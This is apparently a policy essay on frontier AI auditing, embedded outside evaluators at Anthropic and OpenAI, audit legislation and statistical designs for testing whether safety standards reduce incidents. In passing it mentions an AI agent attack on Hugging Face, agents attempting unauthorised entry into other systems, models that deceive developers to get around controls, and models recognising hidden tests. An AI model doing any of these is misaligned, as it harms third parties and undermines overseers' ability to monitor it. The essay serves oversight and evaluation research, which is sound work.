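An audit is an examination of a developer's claims and practices by people other than the team responsible for them. Audits differ greatly in how much the auditor must take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of audits for the most advanced AI companies, in which auditors would have access to information that the public cannot see. Auditors would check companies' claims and judge their systems and practices against outside standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, because a model used internally can do harm before anyone outside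 has heard of it.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer unchecked statements and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
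| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the most thorough current audit cannot rule out that a company has deceived the auditor. A regulator comparing two clean reports also needs to know whether the audits were equally thorough.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming a company's, and require companies to disclose financial ties to auditors. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed, since a company may alter its model within days of an audit. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

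There is some evidence that outside reviewers with access find important problems that would be missed by only checking whether a developer had published a report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report about AI that automates research, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

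### Embedded evaluators

The most ambitious arrangement so far came from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training.

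Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms differ considerably, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and, on OpenAI's terms, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
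|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks at first |
| Access | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and their results |
| Publication | No prior approval, with limited redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | Nothing about models in internal use only |

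OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know where information is missing.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the September pledge. OpenAI did not promise employee-level access in its November agreements, which it describes as a first phase. The agreements fall well short of the pledge, but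 they give outsiders more access than they had before.

METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a real check either. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic could also withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Gyges replies that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges seems right about authority, but METR's independence is harder to judge, since its criticism in May shows that it was willing to embarrass Anthropic at least once.

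Access is also of limited use without time. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, Mother Jones reports. If they had split the agents' 70,000 messages and files between them and read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had worse judgement than people.

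Developers worry that anyone who can inspect a model's internal workings might leak them, and that an evaluator with access to several companies is an attractive target for spies. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict terms, and suggest letting only some auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. METR's team of six at Anthropic works on the company's own hardware. Six more people add little risk at a company with a much larger staff, so security concerns justify careful terms but are a weak reason to refuse access. These concerns become more serious if many evaluators each want a team inside.

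### Audit laws and small developers

A company can withdraw a pledge, as several have done with their promises to pause, and some legislators want a firmer basis for audits. California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. This would deal with bad auditors, but an enrolled auditor could still base an audit on documents alone.

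Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, another Californian bill, in 2025. It would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Each body would propose its own standards, so one might test models thoroughly while another mostly inspected policies. If developers could choose the body, they would have a reason to prefer the lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did. The legal protection would strengthen that reason by making an undeserved certificate more valuable.

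Illinois has its own audit measure, SB 315. Under any such law, the value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its published safety framework will pass a company that follows a weak one. To assess outcomes, the auditor would have to run tests, examine records of real use and look for incidents that the company had missed or hidden. Checking compliance is still useful, because a company that ignores its own framework has a problem whatever its test scores are, but it can't show that two companies with clean reports are equally safe.

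Expensive audits may also favour large companies. A $2 million audit would cost 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 10% for one that earns $20 million. Established developers might welcome a requirement that kept new competitors out. Brundage and colleagues would ask for AAL-2 only from the most advanced developers, and would not apply their system to companies whose models are more than a year behind the best. A common fund could also charge developers in proportion to their revenue.

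However, exempting every small company would be a mistake, because attackers look for the weakest safeguards regardless of how much the developer earns. A company with 50 employees whose model can help plan a major cyberattack needs a thorough audit of that danger, while a much larger company that makes only a customer-service chatbot may not.

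## Testing whether a narrower gap lowered the risk

A regulator that has designed a standard and arranged honest audits still has to find out whether the standard reduced harm. Comparing the number of serious incidents before and after developers adopt it works badly when incidents are rare, because a period without incidents is compatible with a wide range of risk levels.

Suppose a developer completes 100 deployments without an incident. If the deployments are independent and each has a chance p of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 3%, so any true rate up to about 3% could plausibly have produced the clean record. More generally, after n trials without an event, the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate runs from zero to about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

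The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial before being reassured that they found none. If a developer notices only half of its incidents, 100 deployments with no noticed incidents are compatible with a rate as high as about 6%.

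Detecting an improvement takes far more data. Suppose a standard cuts the chance of an incident per deployment from 2% to 1%. Researchers usually want a study to have at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of deployments needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

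where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives about 2,300 deployments before the standard and 2,300 after. If both rates are ten times lower, it gives about 23,500.

Counting serious incidents at whole companies is an impractical test because it would take decades. To detect a fall from developer B's 5% yearly chance of a serious incident to developer A's 1%, a regulator would need about 280 developer-years of data in each group. Nine developers would take 31 years to supply each group, or 62 years in total.

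A regulator therefore has to count something more frequent, such as minor breaches per agent task. Developers run enough tasks, but the tasks are not independent, because one flaw in a model can cause many failures. Suppose each model contributes 1,000 tasks, and outcomes within a model have a correlation of just 0.01. The number of observations needed in each group then rises from 2,300 to about 25,000, which requires 25 different models per group.

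### Injury rates in construction

The injury rate that was falsely reassuring at Texas City is also based on small numbers of injuries. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They tested how well statistical models fitted to each company's past injury rates predicted later ones. They concluded that changes in the rate were 96–98% random, and that past rates had reasonable predictive power only after at least 100 months of data. Last year's injury rate therefore gives a customer little basis for choosing a contractor.

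One of their invented examples shows why. A medium-sized company has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours of work, or 1.4 per 200,000 hours, while a large one has 24 in 6 million hours, or 0.8. The medium-sized company's rate is nearly twice as high, but the 95% confidence intervals, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap considerably. If the companies had the same true rate, the medium-sized one would still have at least 7 of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time.

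Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between injury rates and deaths. Deaths are so rare that the study could have missed a weak association, but its results give companies no basis for treating a falling injury rate as evidence that fewer workers will die. The reported total of 3.26 trillion worker-hours is probably an error, because it would require more than 100 million full-time workers at ten companies. The argument from small counts doesn't depend on that total, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

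Hallowell and colleagues point out that by the time a company has collected enough data for a stable injury rate, it has usually changed its management and safety programmes, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. They conclude that controlled experiments are needed to show whether a particular safety measure worked. AI developers replace their models within months, which makes simple before-and-after comparisons even less reliable.

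### Substitutes for rare disasters

Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an agent trying a stolen password that a filter blocks. They are far more common than disasters, so a regulator can detect a change in their rate sooner. But a better safeguard can increase the number of near misses. If B's agents make 50 attempts to break into other systems and 10 succeed, B has 40 near misses. A new filter that stops 8 of those 10 raises near misses to 48 and cuts breaches to 2. Counting all attempts separately from successful ones avoids this confusion, but the regulator still doesn't know what proportion of attempts would have ended in disaster.

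Incident reports depend on people's willingness to make them. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines aviation records from many countries, cites evidence that voluntary reports in American commercial aviation rose after accidents. Pilots interviewed in Greece said that fear of blame and damage to their careers discouraged reporting. For similar reasons, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, guidance for drug companies advises against using voluntary reporting rates to classify how common a side effect is.

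Reported breaches also rise when companies look harder for them. Suppose B has 20 breaches a year and detects 30% of them, so it reports 6. After a new standard, it has 12 breaches and detects 75%, so it reports 9. Reports have risen by half while breaches have fallen by 40%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, lists investment in detection among the factors that bias OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures.

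A regulator could estimate the detection rate by having testers plant harmless imitation breaches in a developer's systems. If the monitors catch 30 of 100, the developer is probably missing many real ones too. The estimate will be too high if real breaches are harder to recognise than planted ones.

The best protection against gaming is to use indicators that developers don't know anyone will use. The national school test played a similar role in Texas. For AI, testers could pose as ordinary customers and give agents tasks copied from real work. Other companies could also record how often agents tried to enter their systems without permission.

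Hidden tests can leak, and models may recognise them, so the regulator should compare test results with records of real use wherever it can.

### A study of a new minimum standard

Suppose a regulator plans to require at least 80 points on a test of whether agents stay within their permissions. For a year beforehand, it records incidents per million agent tasks for every product covered by the standard, and outside testers run a hidden test. The regulator then randomly selects half of the products to comply in January, and the rest must comply a year later. Between the two deadlines, the second group's results show roughly what would have happened without the standard.

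The lottery matters because products chosen for their low scores would tend to score higher on a second test anyway, as some had merely been unlucky on the first. Without a late group, researchers comparing one year with the next could also mistake the effect of an event that affected everyone, such as the discovery of a new method of attack, for an effect of the standard.

The table gives invented results for A and B, whose products are both in the early group. For simplicity, nothing changes in the late group. A already scores 80, so it doesn't need to change anything.

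| Situation | Published score | Failures on the hidden test | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in every case | 80 | 2% | 10 |
| B, before the standard | 60 | 10% | 50 |
| B, after real improvement | 80 | 2% | 10 |
| B, after gaming | 80 | 10% | 50 |
| B, if the standard has no effect | 60 | 10% | 50 |

The published score is the same after real improvement as after gaming, so only the other two columns can distinguish them. Those columns can't show B's motives, because honest work on a test that doesn't measure the risk would produce the same results as deliberate gaming. Either would be a reason to change the test, but punishing B would require separate evidence of cheating.

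A's results also need tracking. If its failures on the hidden test rise while its published score stays at 80, the standard may have diverted its engineers from more useful work.

By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 10% to 2% on the hidden test requires about 135 independent scenarios before the standard and 135 after. Detecting a fall from 10% to 6% requires about 720 in each period. Detecting a fall from 50 incidents per million tasks to 10 requires roughly 300,000 tasks in each period, and more if failures cluster. The regulator would also need many products in each group, because B might have released a better model that year for unrelated reasons.

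Before the lottery, the regulator should publish the rules for interpreting the results, so that officials who promoted the standard can't later pick whichever measure happened to improve. It might decide that the standard has worked if hidden failures fall by at least a third relative to the late group and incidents, corrected for detection, also fall. If published scores rise but the data rule out a fall of a third in hidden failures, it would conclude that developers had gamed the standard or that the test was poor. If scores rise no more than in the late group and the other measures don't change, it would conclude that the standard had no effect. If there are too few data to choose between these conclusions, it should call the result inconclusive.

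Attackers who move between products could make the standard look better than it is. Suppose each group suffers 100 successful attacks a year, and attackers shift 40 of those attacks from the early group to the late one. The early group now suffers 60 and the late group 140, a difference of 80, although the total hasn't changed. The regulator therefore has to track the total as well as the difference. It should also track the number of tasks, in case developers respond to the standard by running more of them.

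Assigning products at random can also make the study underestimate the benefit when a developer has products in each group. If its engineers apply what they learn to all of them, the late products will improve early. Assigning whole developers at random avoids this but leaves far fewer units to compare.

Some people will object to leaving half of the products without a safeguard for a year. If the danger is urgent, the regulator could shorten the delay to a few months, though this would yield less data. If it has too few inspectors to check everyone at once, a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. Even a successful study would give direct evidence only about the fairly common failures it counted, not about catastrophes.

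### Incident data in 2026

The best-known public sources on AI incidents draw mainly on news reports. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news reports on a similar range of incidents.

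Famous companies and dramatic events are over-represented among recorded incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors, and found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's owner. Heavy use and close press attention probably explain much of both companies' counts. Slow harms tend to be missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report.

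*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows that raw incident counts can mislead. It examines conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The paper estimates that the number of these harmful conversations rose proportionally much less, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which American users sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from about 60% to 33%.

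These estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. Mengesha and colleagues' model gave only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend. They also say it would be hard to match the available data to the period of a particular policy, which the proposed study would have to do.

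Governments have begun to collect reports directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

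*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the law defines a critical incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded that three of the law's four categories did not apply to the attack and that the fourth might not either. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public can't see the reports developers do file, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities have no mandate to combine or publish them.

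Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked California to widen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they could breach other companies' security. This would produce better data, but the number of known incidents would probably jump when the change took effect, even if models had become no more dangerous. A regulator would therefore need to finish changing the definition before recording a baseline.

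Developers have the most useful data, because they know how many tasks their agents run, when each model changed and what their monitors found. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse reports that developers keep internal. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state's attorney general says the company failed to provide detailed information on dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told CBS News that since the attack it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour.

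Public data cannot support the proposed study because they lack complete incident counts, task counts and detection rates for each product. A regulator with access to developers' records could probably run the study for common failures if it required every developer to use the same definitions.

If all six signatories of the White House Accord adopt their minimum internal standards around the January deadline, researchers won't be able to compare early adopters with late ones. They will have to compare the signatories with companies outside the agreement, which already differed from them in many ways. Developers could still preserve a baseline by keeping their incident logs and copies of their current models, because testers can run a hidden test on a stored model long after the developer has replaced it.
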